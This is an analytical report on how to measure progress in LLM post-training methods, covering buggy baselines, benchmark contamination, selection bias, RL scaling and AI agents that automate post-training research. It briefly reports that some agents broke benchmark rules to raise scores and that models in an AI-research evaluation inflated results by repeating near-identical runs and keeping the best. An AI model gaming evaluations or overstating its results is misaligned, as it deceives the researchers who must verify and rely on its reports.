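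A software bug can lower a baseline without anyone noticing. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) examined newer methods that blend SFT and RL into one stage. These methods appeared to beat the usual sequence of SFT followed by RL, but many of the papers on them relied on SFT results from software with two bugs.

The more serious bug was in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library. To save memory, the library splits each batch into pieces and adds up their gradients before updating the model. From September 2024, one of its memory-saving modes passed on only the gradient from the first piece, so each SFT update left out most of the batch. The other bug gave the wrong weight to responses of different lengths. Fixing both raised the average SFT score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 48.3% to 54.0%.

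With working software, SFT followed by RL averaged 57.0% on six maths tests, compared with 53.2% for the best of the newer methods. It still scored higher than the newer methods with 50 RL steps instead of 500, while using fewer operations than they did. Anyone who trusted the original comparisons would have recorded progress where there was none. The repair creates the opposite problem, because it looks like a sudden improvement in method to a developer who had been using the faulty library.

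Better evaluation practice can have a similar effect. Ho and colleagues warned in 2024 that researchers may have adopted more favourable ways of scoring over time, which would make later models look more efficient than they are.

A fair comparison gives the old method as much care as the new one. *The Model Knows Another Way* (2026) matched the number of rollouts across methods, gave each competing method it reproduced three tuning runs, and reported the configuration that did best on held-out problems. The result can also depend on what is matched. In a route-planning study, *Baseline-Free Policy Optimization for Neural Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), GRPO beat every other method after the same number of passes through the data, but GRPO had made eight times as many updates. With updates matched, POMO, one of those methods, did about 1.5% better.

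### Tests that models have seen or nearly finished

LIMR, an RL-trained version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, scored 10 points higher than its base model on AIME 2024 and about a point lower on AIME 2025. The 2025 contest was harder, but memorisation probably explains part of the difference. In Wu and colleagues' test, the base model could complete 6 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems and none from 2025. It also gave the right answer to 53.6% of MATH-500 problems without seeing the last 40% of each question.

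If newer base models were trained on more of the test questions, they will need less RL to reach a given score, and progress will look faster than it is. Wu and colleagues used freshly generated arithmetic problems, which are certain not to be in the training data but test a narrow skill. New contests test a broader range of skills, but their problems stay out of the training data only until the next generation of models. Researchers can at least test last year's open models on this year's contest.

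Even a clean test stops being useful once models get nearly everything right. Limozin and colleagues' best model scored 92% on MATH-500, so a better recipe could gain at most 8 points. Researchers then move to a harder test on which earlier recipes have no published scores.

### Unpublished budgets

Estimating efficiency requires knowing how much compute developers used, and they rarely disclose this for post-training. Epoch AI therefore describes even the broader estimates of training efficiency as mostly about pretraining.

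Suppose a developer's old model used 100 units of compute for pretraining and 1 for RL, and its new model used 100 for each. If the old methods would have needed 400 units in total to match the new model, the true efficiency gain is twofold. An analyst who knows only the pretraining figure would report a fourfold gain, because they would attribute the effect of the extra RL compute to better methods.

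The boundary between the stages has also become less clear. Many developers now add mid-training, in which the model still learns to predict the next token, but from selected text such as mathematics, code and worked solutions. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment in which mid-training Llama models on good mathematical text improved their performance both before and after RL. A developer who moves worked solutions from SFT into mid-training could therefore report using less compute for post-training without saving any overall.

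Outsiders may not know which other models were used to build a given model. Epoch AI thinks there is some chance that OpenAI partly distilled o3 from GPT-4.5. If so, o3's own training compute is only part of the compute needed to build it.

Developers could solve much of this problem by publishing the compute used at every stage, including the generation of training data. Adding up all the stages would also make the boundaries between them matter less. But a total can't show whether pretraining or post-training improved, and developers have commercial reasons to keep the details private.

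### When better methods and bigger budgets go together

Suppose two labs release models in the same year, and the larger lab uses ten times as much compute. With identical methods, a tenfold increase in compute would add 10 points to a score. A year later, both labs use ten times as much compute as before and score 20 points higher. Better methods therefore contributed the other 10 points, as much as another tenfold increase in compute would have.

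An analyst might estimate the effect of compute from the gap between the two labs in the first year, but this works only if the labs' methods are equally good.

| Larger lab's methods | Gap between the labs | Points left for better methods | Estimated efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good | 10 points | 10 | 10× |
| Better, by 5 points | 15 points | 5 | 2.2× |
| Worse, by 5 points | 5 points | 15 | 1,000× |

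In the last row, the error leads the analyst to attribute too few points to compute and therefore too many to methods. It also leads the analyst to overestimate how much compute it would take to gain the points attributed to methods.

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, makes this argument about the 2024 pretraining estimate. In a simplified version that considers only the amount of training data, $D$, the loss $L$ in year $Y$ follows

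$$\ln L = \ln B - \beta \ln D - \beta_{\text{year}}(Y - Y_0) - \beta\epsilon$$

where $B$ is a constant, $Y_0$ is the reference year, and $\epsilon$ is how much better a lab's methods are than the norm for that year. The rate of progress is $\beta_{\text{year}}/\beta$. The analyst can't observe $\epsilon$ and has to leave it out, which distorts the result if $\epsilon$ is correlated with $D$.

The correlation between the size of a lab's dataset and the quality of its methods could be positive or negative. Labs with the largest datasets may also have the best engineers, which would make measured progress too slow. Or a lab with better methods may use less data because it can beat its competitors without more, which would make measured progress too fast. Using the real dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 study, Whitfill simulated a true rate of 45% a year. The usual analysis gave 16.5% when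 the correlation was 0.5 and 93% when it was −0.5. He cautions that these figures depend on how much he assumed labs' methods vary.

Whitfill's figure of a possible ninefold overestimate comes from comparing two values of $\beta$. Experiments that hold methods fixed find a $\beta$ of about 0.37, but the 2024 study estimated about 0.04, and a smaller $\beta$ means a higher estimated rate of progress. Whitfill calls this a first pass, since the two values could differ for many other reasons. A ninefold correction would lengthen the doubling time for efficiency from 8.4 months to more than six years. That seems too slow, because *Pretraining progress is mostly data* found a doubling time of about 18 months by training models with both the old and new recipes, which avoids this bias.

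Nobody has applied the argument to RL in the same detail, but developers' choices in RL should create a similar problem. Khatri and colleagues found that their baseline recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, while their final recipe was still improving at 100,000. A developer with an unstable recipe has no reason to pay for a long run, so better recipes will tend to be used with more compute. On the other hand, a lab that is behind may use more RL compute to make up for weaker methods. An analyst who doesn't know which pattern dominates can't tell the direction of the error.

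Whitfill suggests experiments that assign methods or compute at random. Failing that, analysts could look for an event that changes a lab's compute but not its methods. A delayed shipment of chips might qualify, although a lab short of chips may also work harder on efficiency.

### When no multiplier exists

Suppose an old and a new RL recipe both follow the S-shaped curve from the section on RL compute. Solving that equation for compute gives the amount needed to reach a score $R$:

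$$C = C_{\text{mid}}\left(\frac{R - R_0}{A - R}\right)^{1/B}$$

As $R$ approaches the ceiling $A$, the denominator approaches zero and the compute grows without limit. Above the ceiling, the equation has no solution.

The table uses ceilings of 52% and 61%, which Khatri and colleagues estimated before and after they increased the precision of the model's final layer. The other values are illustrative and the same for both recipes: a starting score of 30%, a midpoint of 2,500 GPU-hours and a steepness of 2.

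| Score to reach | Old recipe (GPU-hours) | New recipe (GPU-hours) | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2,300 | 1,700 | 1.3× |
| 45% | 3,700 | 2,400 | 1.5× |
| 50% | 7,900 | 3,400 | 2.3× |
| 51.9% | 37,000 | 3,900 | 9.5× |
| 55% | Impossible | 5,100 | Undefined |

The same pair of recipes can therefore show almost any efficiency gain, depending on the performance target. Estimates outside RL can also depend heavily on the target. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) found that the compute needed to reach 60% accuracy at recognising images halved every 7.7 months, an efficiency gain of about 3× a year. At 88% accuracy it halved every 0.67 months, which would be a gain of nearly 250,000× a year.

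The difference in score at a fixed budget can always be calculated. In this example, the new recipe scores 7 points higher at 5,000 GPU-hours and 9 points higher at 50,000. Publishing these differences alongside the compute ratios at several scores would describe the change far better than a single multiplier.

Calling the multiplier undefined can also be a mistake, because ceilings estimated from short runs are uncertain. The 9-point gap used here nearly vanished within the full ScaleRL recipe. Even a real ceiling applies only to one base model. The old recipe might reach 55% from a larger base model, so a ratio of total compute, including pretraining, could still be finite.

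### No agreed way to rank algorithms

Vinitsky (2026), in *RL is bottlenecked by evaluation, not algorithms*, asks why people still use variants of PPO ten years after its invention. He thinks the reason is that RL researchers have many benchmarks but no agreed way to rank algorithms from the results, not that they lack better algorithms.

He argues that every paper on a new algorithm is implicitly a claim about generalisation. Readers care about their own problems, which the paper never tested, rather than the benchmark itself. Generalisation was easier to judge in computer vision because the field's standard image-recognition test was useful in itself and resembled many other tasks. RL has no equivalent, so readers take the main idea from a paper and ignore its results. Most stay with PPO because they know it has worked in games, robotics and language models. They accept a newer method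 such as GRPO when it comes with a famous success, even though it may be worse on the next problem.

This fits the history of reasoning models, where most open developers adopted GRPO after R1. But Vinitsky's diagnosis applies less well to companies that sell reasoning models. They know many of the tasks their customers care about and can test models on them directly, even if they don't publish the results.

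There may be no single ranking of RL algorithms. Wei and colleagues found that PPO tends to beat GRPO with small batches, but that GRPO can do better with large ones. *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms* (2026) reports that how RL algorithms rank with little data doesn't reliably predict how they rank with plenty, and that this has led a line of research to wrong conclusions. Researchers could still agree on a rule for ranking algorithms for a stated budget and kind of task.

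Vinitsky proposes testing each new algorithm on a very large number of benchmarks and keeping changes that beat the previous best under a fixed rule. He acknowledges that this takes a lot of compute, and that even 50 repeated runs can be too few for a statistically significant result. *Position*, a paper on benchmarking in RL, concludes that rigorous comparisons will often require too much compute to be practical. Faster simulators reduce this problem for games and control tasks, but not for a language model that has to write 10,000 tokens per attempt.

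### Rerunning old recipes

The most informative experiment would run recipes from different dates on the same base models, with the same problems and the same limits on answer length. Khatri and colleagues have done part of this by comparing ScaleRL with versions of DeepSeek's GRPO, DAPO, MiniMax-M1's recipe and Mistral's Magistral on one 8-billion-parameter model. The recipes date from January to October 2025, and ScaleRL had the highest performance ceiling. But Khatri and colleagues were looking for a good recipe rather than measuring a yearly rate of progress, and they used only one base model and mostly maths problems.

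A fuller version could use five recipes, including one from 2026, on three base models from different families, because results may depend on the base model. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trace some contradictory RL findings, such as the claim that one training example can work as well as a whole dataset, to how well the base model already suits the task. Base models of different sizes would also help show whether efficiency gains grow with scale, which Ho and colleagues had too little data to test in 2025.

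Running each combination three times would take 45 runs. At 16,000 GPU-hours each, they would use 720,000 GPU-hours, less than twice what Khatri and colleagues used for their whole study. At DeepSeek's assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, the runs would cost about $1.4 million, though newer chips cost more to rent.

Each run would give a score at every smaller budget too. But a recipe's best batch size depends on the budget, so researchers would have to tune each recipe separately for short and long runs, and tune old and new recipes equally. Some recipes would also need much longer runs. When Khatri and colleagues compared two batch sizes, the one that was behind overtook the other only at around 40,000 GPU-hours. Extending one run per recipe to 100,000 GPU-hours would add another 420,000 GPU-hours in total.

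Testing on 1,000 held-out problems would keep the standard error below 1.6 percentage points, and drawing them from contests held after every base model was released would guard against memorised answers. The researchers would choose the budgets themselves, so neither secrecy nor Whitfill's selection bias would affect the comparison.

Pairing every recipe with base models from different years would also separate progress in RL from progress in pretraining, much as *Pretraining progress is mostly data* separated the effect of better models from that of better data. The test would cover only published recipes, but frontier labs could run it on their own past recipes, including those for long agent tasks, and some may already know the result.

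## Will cheap experiments and automated research speed up post-training?

Many post-training experiments take only hours on a single chip, and AI agents can already run some of them from start to finish. This is a good reason to expect faster progress, but small runs often give misleading results, and frontier labs now train on tasks that make each attempt longer and more expensive. AI seems to be speeding up research at Anthropic, but the public evidence doesn't separate post-training from the company's other work.

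### From seven GPU-hours to 100,000

Researchers can test a post-training idea on an open base model instead of training a new one. They can change the recipe, train for a few hours and have a program score the answers. The table shows how many experiments $1 million would buy at DeepSeek's assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, based on runs from earlier sections. Those runs used different chips, so the counts are rough.

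| Experiment | GPU-hours each | Number for $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning s1 on 1,000 solutions | 7 | 71,000 |
| Training a 7-billion-parameter model with Dr. GRPO | 216 | 2,300 |
| DeepScaleR's RL run | 3,800 | 130 |
| One of Khatri and colleagues' longer comparison runs | 16,000 | 31 |
| Their largest run | 100,000 | 5 |

For the smallest experiments, a researcher's time can easily cost more than the compute, since someone has to write the code, start the run and interpret the result. If agents take over that work, a lab could run many more of these experiments.

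Running more trials also produces more lucky results. The AIME 2024 score of DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter model has a standard deviation of 4.8 points across repeated runs of the test. If an agent tried 20 useless changes and tested each one once, the best would look about 9 points better than it really was, on average. With 100 useless changes, the overestimate would be about 12 points. Testing every model ten times would shrink these figures to about 3 and 4 points. Repeated testing is practical for small models, but it doesn't remove the luck in the training runs themselves.

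### Ideas that work only in small runs

Short runs often fail to predict what will help in a large run, as Khatri and colleagues found with batch sizes and numerical precision. Small tests can also miss problems, such as the numerical fault that stopped MiniMax's M1 from learning but did not appear in the company's smaller models.

Pretraining has the same difficulty, since some of its gains also depend on scale. But pretraining researchers can usually follow a smooth loss curve across several model sizes, while performance in an RL run can stay flat for hundreds of steps and then rise sharply, as it did for Sun and colleagues.

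A hypothetical example shows which tests use the most compute. Suppose a lab has 1,000 ideas, 20 of which would help in a large run. It first tests each idea for 216 GPU-hours. 80% of the good ideas and 5% of the bad ones pass, so 16 good ideas and 49 bad ones go on to a second test, which takes 16,000 GPU-hours per idea.

| | Small tests | Large tests | Total per good idea found |
|---|---|---|---|
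| Small test passes 5% of bad ideas | 216,000 GPU-hours | 1.04 million GPU-hours | 79,000 GPU-hours |
| Small tests cost nothing | 0 | 1.04 million GPU-hours | 65,000 GPU-hours |
| Small test passes 1% of bad ideas | 216,000 GPU-hours | 416,000 GPU-hours | 40,000 GPU-hours |

Making the small tests more reliable saves half the compute, compared with 17% if the tests used no compute at all. If agents supplied ten times as many ideas of the same quality, the lab would need ten times as much compute for the large tests. Automation therefore helps more if agents get better at choosing ideas, or at predicting the results of large runs from small ones. Khatri and colleagues have made a start on prediction by fitting curves, but they have only extrapolated a run by a factor of two or three.

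### Longer tasks and higher entry costs

Lambert argued in November 2026 that complete post-training at the frontier was rapidly becoming less accessible because of the resources it needs. He compared the situation to pretraining in early 2023 and thought funding and commitment could solve the problem.

Longer tasks are one of his main reasons. In the Microsoft AI run, the median attempt took 2 minutes on following instructions, 7 on maths and science problems, 12 on using tools, 51 on web research and 93 on software engineering. A typical software attempt had 249 turns, while a maths problem took one.

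This adds waiting time as well as compute. If every update has to wait for a new batch of attempts, 100 updates take at least 12 hours at 7 minutes each, but six and a half days at 93 minutes each. The slowest attempts would lengthen both times. Buying more chips allows larger batches or more experiments at once, but doesn't shorten individual attempts. Asynchronous training avoids much of the wait, but trains on staler data.

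Other compute requirements are easy to miss in small experiments. Labs often need a second language model to grade work that a simple program can't check. Lambert also cites OpenAI's estimate that monitoring its models' reasoning added about 20% to the compute used for the inference being monitored. Many recipes now involve training several specialist models before merging them, so studying the whole process requires training all of them. By Lambert's account, post-training recipes changed more in the past year than in the previous three.

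These costs don't prevent useful small-scale work. JustRL's run took about 11,500 GPU-hours, or $23,000 at the hourly price DeepSeek assumed. But if only a few companies can test ideas in complete recipes, fewer people will find out which ideas still work there, and those companies may not publish what they learn.

### Ten hours on one chip

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measured how well AI agents do post-training by themselves. An agent receives a base model, a target benchmark, internet access and one H100 chip for 10 hours. It gets no starter code or training data, and has to choose the method, find the data and deliver a trained model. The study used four base models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters and seven benchmarks, so each agent had 28 jobs.

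In one of these jobs, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve Gemma-3-4B at writing Python functions. It found a public dataset, wrote a filter to remove test questions and started training on 203,000 examples. The run timed out after almost six hours, when it was 38% complete. The agent then cut the dataset to 20,000 examples and fixed a missing file, and the model scored 28.7%. A final run with 30,000 examples raised the score to 37.3%, from zero before training. The agent's language-model calls cost $4.62, and the chip would have cost up to $30. A person with some experience would probably have checked how long the first run would take, but the agent recovered competently.

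The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the base models and 51.1% for the versions their developers post-trained. The average gives more weight to benchmarks where the gap between those two sets of models is small, so it tracks the average share of the gap that an agent closes, which was 36% for Opus 4.6.

| Benchmark | Base models | Opus 4.6's models | Official models | Share of gap closed |
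|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling | 1.5% | 75.9% | 85.0% | 89% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 8.5% | 25.5% | 36.2% | 61% |
| School maths | 20.4% | 41.0% | 87.0% | 31% |
| Health advice | 9.5% | 18.8% | 43.3% | 28% |
| Programming | 12.8% | 24.7% | 71.5% | 20% |
| Contest maths (AIME 2025) | 1.7% | 5.0% | 29.2% | 12% |
| Creative writing | 1.3% | 7.8% | 70.2% | 9% |

Much of this improvement came from teaching the models to answer in the right format. On the science questions, random guessing would score 25%, so the base models were failing to give usable answers and the trained ones did no better than chance. Showing the base models a few worked examples in the prompt, with no training, raised their average to 18.1%. The same prompting scored 5.1% on AIME and no agent scored higher, so in March 2026 the agents had added essentially nothing to contest-level reasoning.

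The agents did beat the official models on some narrow tasks. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's own version. On the same test, an agent trained SmolLM3-3B to 91%, compared with 84% for the official version. In another case, an agent's model scored 33% on the science questions, compared with 31% for the official one. But Google and the other developers were building models for general use, while the agents could sacrifice other abilities to raise one score. Some agents also broke the rules to raise their scores, and any run that the benchmark's judge caught received the base model's score.

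Progress has been quick. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored 9.9%, and Opus 4.5, released two months later, scored 17.1%. By October 2026, PostTrain Agent, from the AIBuildAI team, led the leaderboard with 46.6%, which closes 90% of the gap. It has probably improved at reasoning too, because if it still closed only 12% of the gap on contest maths, it would have to beat the official models on average across the other six tests.

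*让AI自己给大模型做后训练* (2026), a Chinese-language article on NetEase, describes two versions of the system. The earlier version explored a tree of experiments, with each branch modifying a previous attempt. It kept making mistakes that took a whole training run to discover, such as picking a method that no software library supported or using settings meant for a model of another size. The new version consults a library of several hundred files on methods, datasets, software and the order of work. It also writes its own search plan for each task, which can include generating data or merging several trained models.

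The library's files come from published papers, code and training records, and people checked their scope. So some of the gain comes from giving an agent better access to what human researchers already know. That access is valuable to a company that wants to adapt an open model but has no experienced team. It helps a frontier lab less, because the lab already has such a team and needs methods that nobody has written down.

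Agents can also improve the data a student model learns from. Developers usually keep a teacher's successful attempts and discard the rest, but a successful attempt may still include wild guesses and superficial checks. AutoMaster, from Renmin University of China, analyzes both the teacher's and the student's attempts, then writes instructions that make the teacher work more carefully. 智东西's *人大高瓴开源AutoMaster* (2026) reports that two Qwen3.5 students, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, scored 1.4 to 9.0 points higher on terminal, search and software tasks with AutoMaster than with ordinary fine-tuning. Both methods used the same teacher, pool of tasks and number of examples (512).

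That comparison doesn't hold compute constant, because AutoMaster analyses attempts and trains over several rounds. But because the training set was small, testing a surprising idea also took little compute. In all six comparisons, students scored 2.2 to 4.0 points higher when their training examples kept the instructions given to the teacher, even though the final tests didn't include those instructions.

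### Inventing a method

Finding new methods is harder than applying known ones well. Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests whether AI models can find new methods. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports its first results, which are on post-training. Owen and Bye gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 a strong existing recipe, 3,000 GPU-hours each and no internet access, and asked them for a new technique that would do better. They compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself using its earlier mistakes. Human researchers had published SDPO too recently for either model to have seen it.

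Neither came close to matching SDPO. On a generous reading, Sol's method produced 35% of SDPO's improvement, apparently by reusing older ideas. It also slowed training considerably, and at equal training time only 15% of the improvement remained. Fable 5's technique gave no real improvement.

Both models inflated their results by repeating nearly identical runs and keeping the best scores, the problem of lucky trials described above. A person therefore had to check everything they reported. This checking makes cheap experiments less valuable to a lab and takes time from the people best able to do other research.

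Newer models struggled even when they had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly reconstructing the method. Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several disappointing experiments. None of the models matched the original result, so they seem to have trouble carrying out difficult ideas as well as coming up with them.

This result comes from one task with one target paper, and Owen and Bye note that models are improving exceptionally fast. The budget may also have been tight, since one of Khatri and colleagues' longer comparison runs, at 16,000 GPU-hours, would have used five times as much. Still, the result is a useful check on PostTrainBench. An agent can close most of the gap to existing models and still contribute very little toward the new methods that algorithmic progress at the frontier requires.

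### Anthropic's doubled pace

Benchmarks like these test agents working alone. Inside a lab, agents work with experienced researchers and far more compute, which could make them much more productive. The most detailed outside study of this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks studying internal data at Anthropic and held some fifteen interviews.

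Using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR estimates that scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. The earlier period already includes the first reasoning models, so this speed-up is in addition to the one the index showed in 2024.

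METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it, but says other factors probably mattered in late 2025. Anthropic credited human research for the gains it could identify in Claude Mythos Preview. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers described early signs of such contributions.

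Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, which are directly relevant to the speed of post-training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that METR saw separate measures for pretraining and RL, including the compute used for each, but the published figures do not separate the two.

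Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that if the overall pace of progress doubles while training compute grows at its old rate, methods have to improve more than twice as fast as before, and she suggests 2.5 to 3 times as fast.

Suppose, using the rates from earlier sections, that training compute grows 4× a year and that better methods used to contribute another factor of 3, so effective compute grew 12× a year. If capability rises steadily with the logarithm of effective compute, progress at 1.9 times that pace would require effective compute to grow by $12^{1.9}$, or about 112×, a year. With training compute still growing 4×, better methods would have to contribute a factor of 28.

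| Pace compared with before | Yearly gain from methods, if it used to be 3× | Yearly gain from methods, if it used to be 10× |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 8× | 44× |
| 1.9 times | 28× | 277× |

Ho's 80% interval for training as a whole was 2× to 50× a year. The estimate for all developers falls within it, while Anthropic's does so only if earlier progress was slow. His interval could be out of date. But the index also rises when models use more compute to answer, and developers may have tuned recent models more closely to its tests. Either effect would make the gain from methods smaller than the table suggests.

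Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. RL works best on such tasks, so any AI-driven speedup in post-training should appear there first. Progress may not be as fast on work that is hard to grade.

### A late start on RL

Anthropic's faster progress could also have come more from RL itself and less from automation. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic adopted large-scale RL later than OpenAI did. On this reading, Anthropic's models scored relatively low on the index earlier, and some of the apparent acceleration is Anthropic making gains that OpenAI had already made.

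The figure falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when other developers are included, which fits this explanation. METR considered two possible reasons for the drop. Earlier scores may have understated Anthropic's progress, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other developers do.

METR's finding about compute is only a partial answer, because moving compute from pretraining to RL could speed up progress on the benchmarks without changing how fast total compute grows. METR had the data to look for such a shift, but readers of the public report don't have access to it.

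In a forum comment, Popst makes a broader version of the argument, suggesting that progress may be temporarily faster because labs are scaling up expensive methods from a very low starting point. Popst notes that the capability index began to rise faster at least 18 months before AI coding tools could have helped researchers much. The low starting point is consistent with the earlier calculation that RL compute could at first grow tenfold while adding only about 9% to the total cost of training.

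If cheap increases in RL compute caused the acceleration, it should fade as they run out, and SemiAnalysis's estimates suggest that post-training already takes more than half of the compute at OpenAI and Anthropic. Progress should stay fast or speed up further if AI assistance is the main cause. Popst's explanation is stronger for 2024 and 2025 than for late 2026, but cheap compute increases and AI assistance could both have contributed at the same time.

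### Code, judgement and experiments

When coding gets faster, other parts of research, such as choosing questions, designing experiments and interpreting results, can become the bottleneck. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, estimated how much this matters using a report that Anthropic's code output had grown eightfold by the second quarter of 2026. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

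His model has two unknowns. One is $g$, the factor by which AI speeds up coding. The other is $\sigma$, which measures how easily extra code can substitute for other research work. When $\sigma$ is close to zero, each piece of research needs a fixed amount of both. In a simple version, where researchers originally spent half their time on code and now divide it as well as possible,

$$\text{code output} = \frac{2g^{\sigma}}{1+g^{\sigma-1}} \qquad\qquad \text{research speed} = \left(\frac{1+g^{\sigma-1}}{2}\right)^{\frac{1}{\sigma-1}}$$

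Both are relative to their old levels. When $\sigma$ is 1, the research speed is $\sqrt{g}$. Setting code output to 8 gives the following results.

| $\sigma$ | Coding speed-up needed | Research speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 270× | 2.5× |
| 0.5 | 23× | 2.7× |
| 1 | 8× | 2.8× |
| 2 | 4.8× | 2.9× |

The estimated research speed-up is between 2.5× and 2.9× across a broad range of assumptions, even though the coding speed-up varies widely. With a low $\sigma$, researchers produce only eight times as much code because they move most of their time to other work. At $\sigma = 0$, code output could at most double, so an eightfold rise seems to rule out a completely rigid bottleneck.

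That inference assumes that the extra code is useful. One commenter on Kwa's post said that faster coding let them test more product ideas, but they found good ones about as often as before. If much of Anthropic's extra code is like this, the true speed-up is lower.

Faster researchers still need compute for their experiments. Cotra uses a simple model in which labour $L$ and experiment compute $K$ matter equally:

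$$\text{rate of improvement in methods} \propto L^{1/2}K^{1/2}$$

With compute fixed, doubling the rate takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. She also allows for diminishing returns, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, and estimates that explaining METR's result takes a labour speed-up of very roughly 10×. Anthropic staff informally report about 12×.

Kwa's model gives a much smaller number. If researchers are 2.7 times as fast, Cotra's formula implies that methods improve about 1.7 times as fast. Because growth in training compute doesn't change, overall progress would be only 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast, using the same two starting rates as in the previous table. That is within METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 but well below its central estimate.

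Several things could explain the difference. Anthropic's tools may have improved a lot between the second quarter and October, or AI may now help with judgement as well as code. Staff may also be overestimating how much faster they work. METR's figure of 1.9 may also include gains unrelated to automation, such as those nostalgebraist and Popst describe.

Equal weights on labour and compute may be too optimistic for post-training. Small experiments on maths problems are limited mostly by researchers' time, so automation should speed them up considerably. Large runs on agent tasks need a lot of compute and can take days no matter who designs them. If labour had an exponent of 0.3 instead of 0.5, a tenfold labour speed-up would double the rate of improvement instead of roughly tripling it.

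Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details of that analysis too. Compute for experiments seems the most likely bottleneck for post-training, because agents can generate ideas much faster than a lab can test them in full-size runs. Agents could reduce the compute needed by finding small experiments that reliably predict the results of large ones. InnovationEval didn't test this, but a lab could by asking agents to forecast the outcomes of large runs it has already completed.
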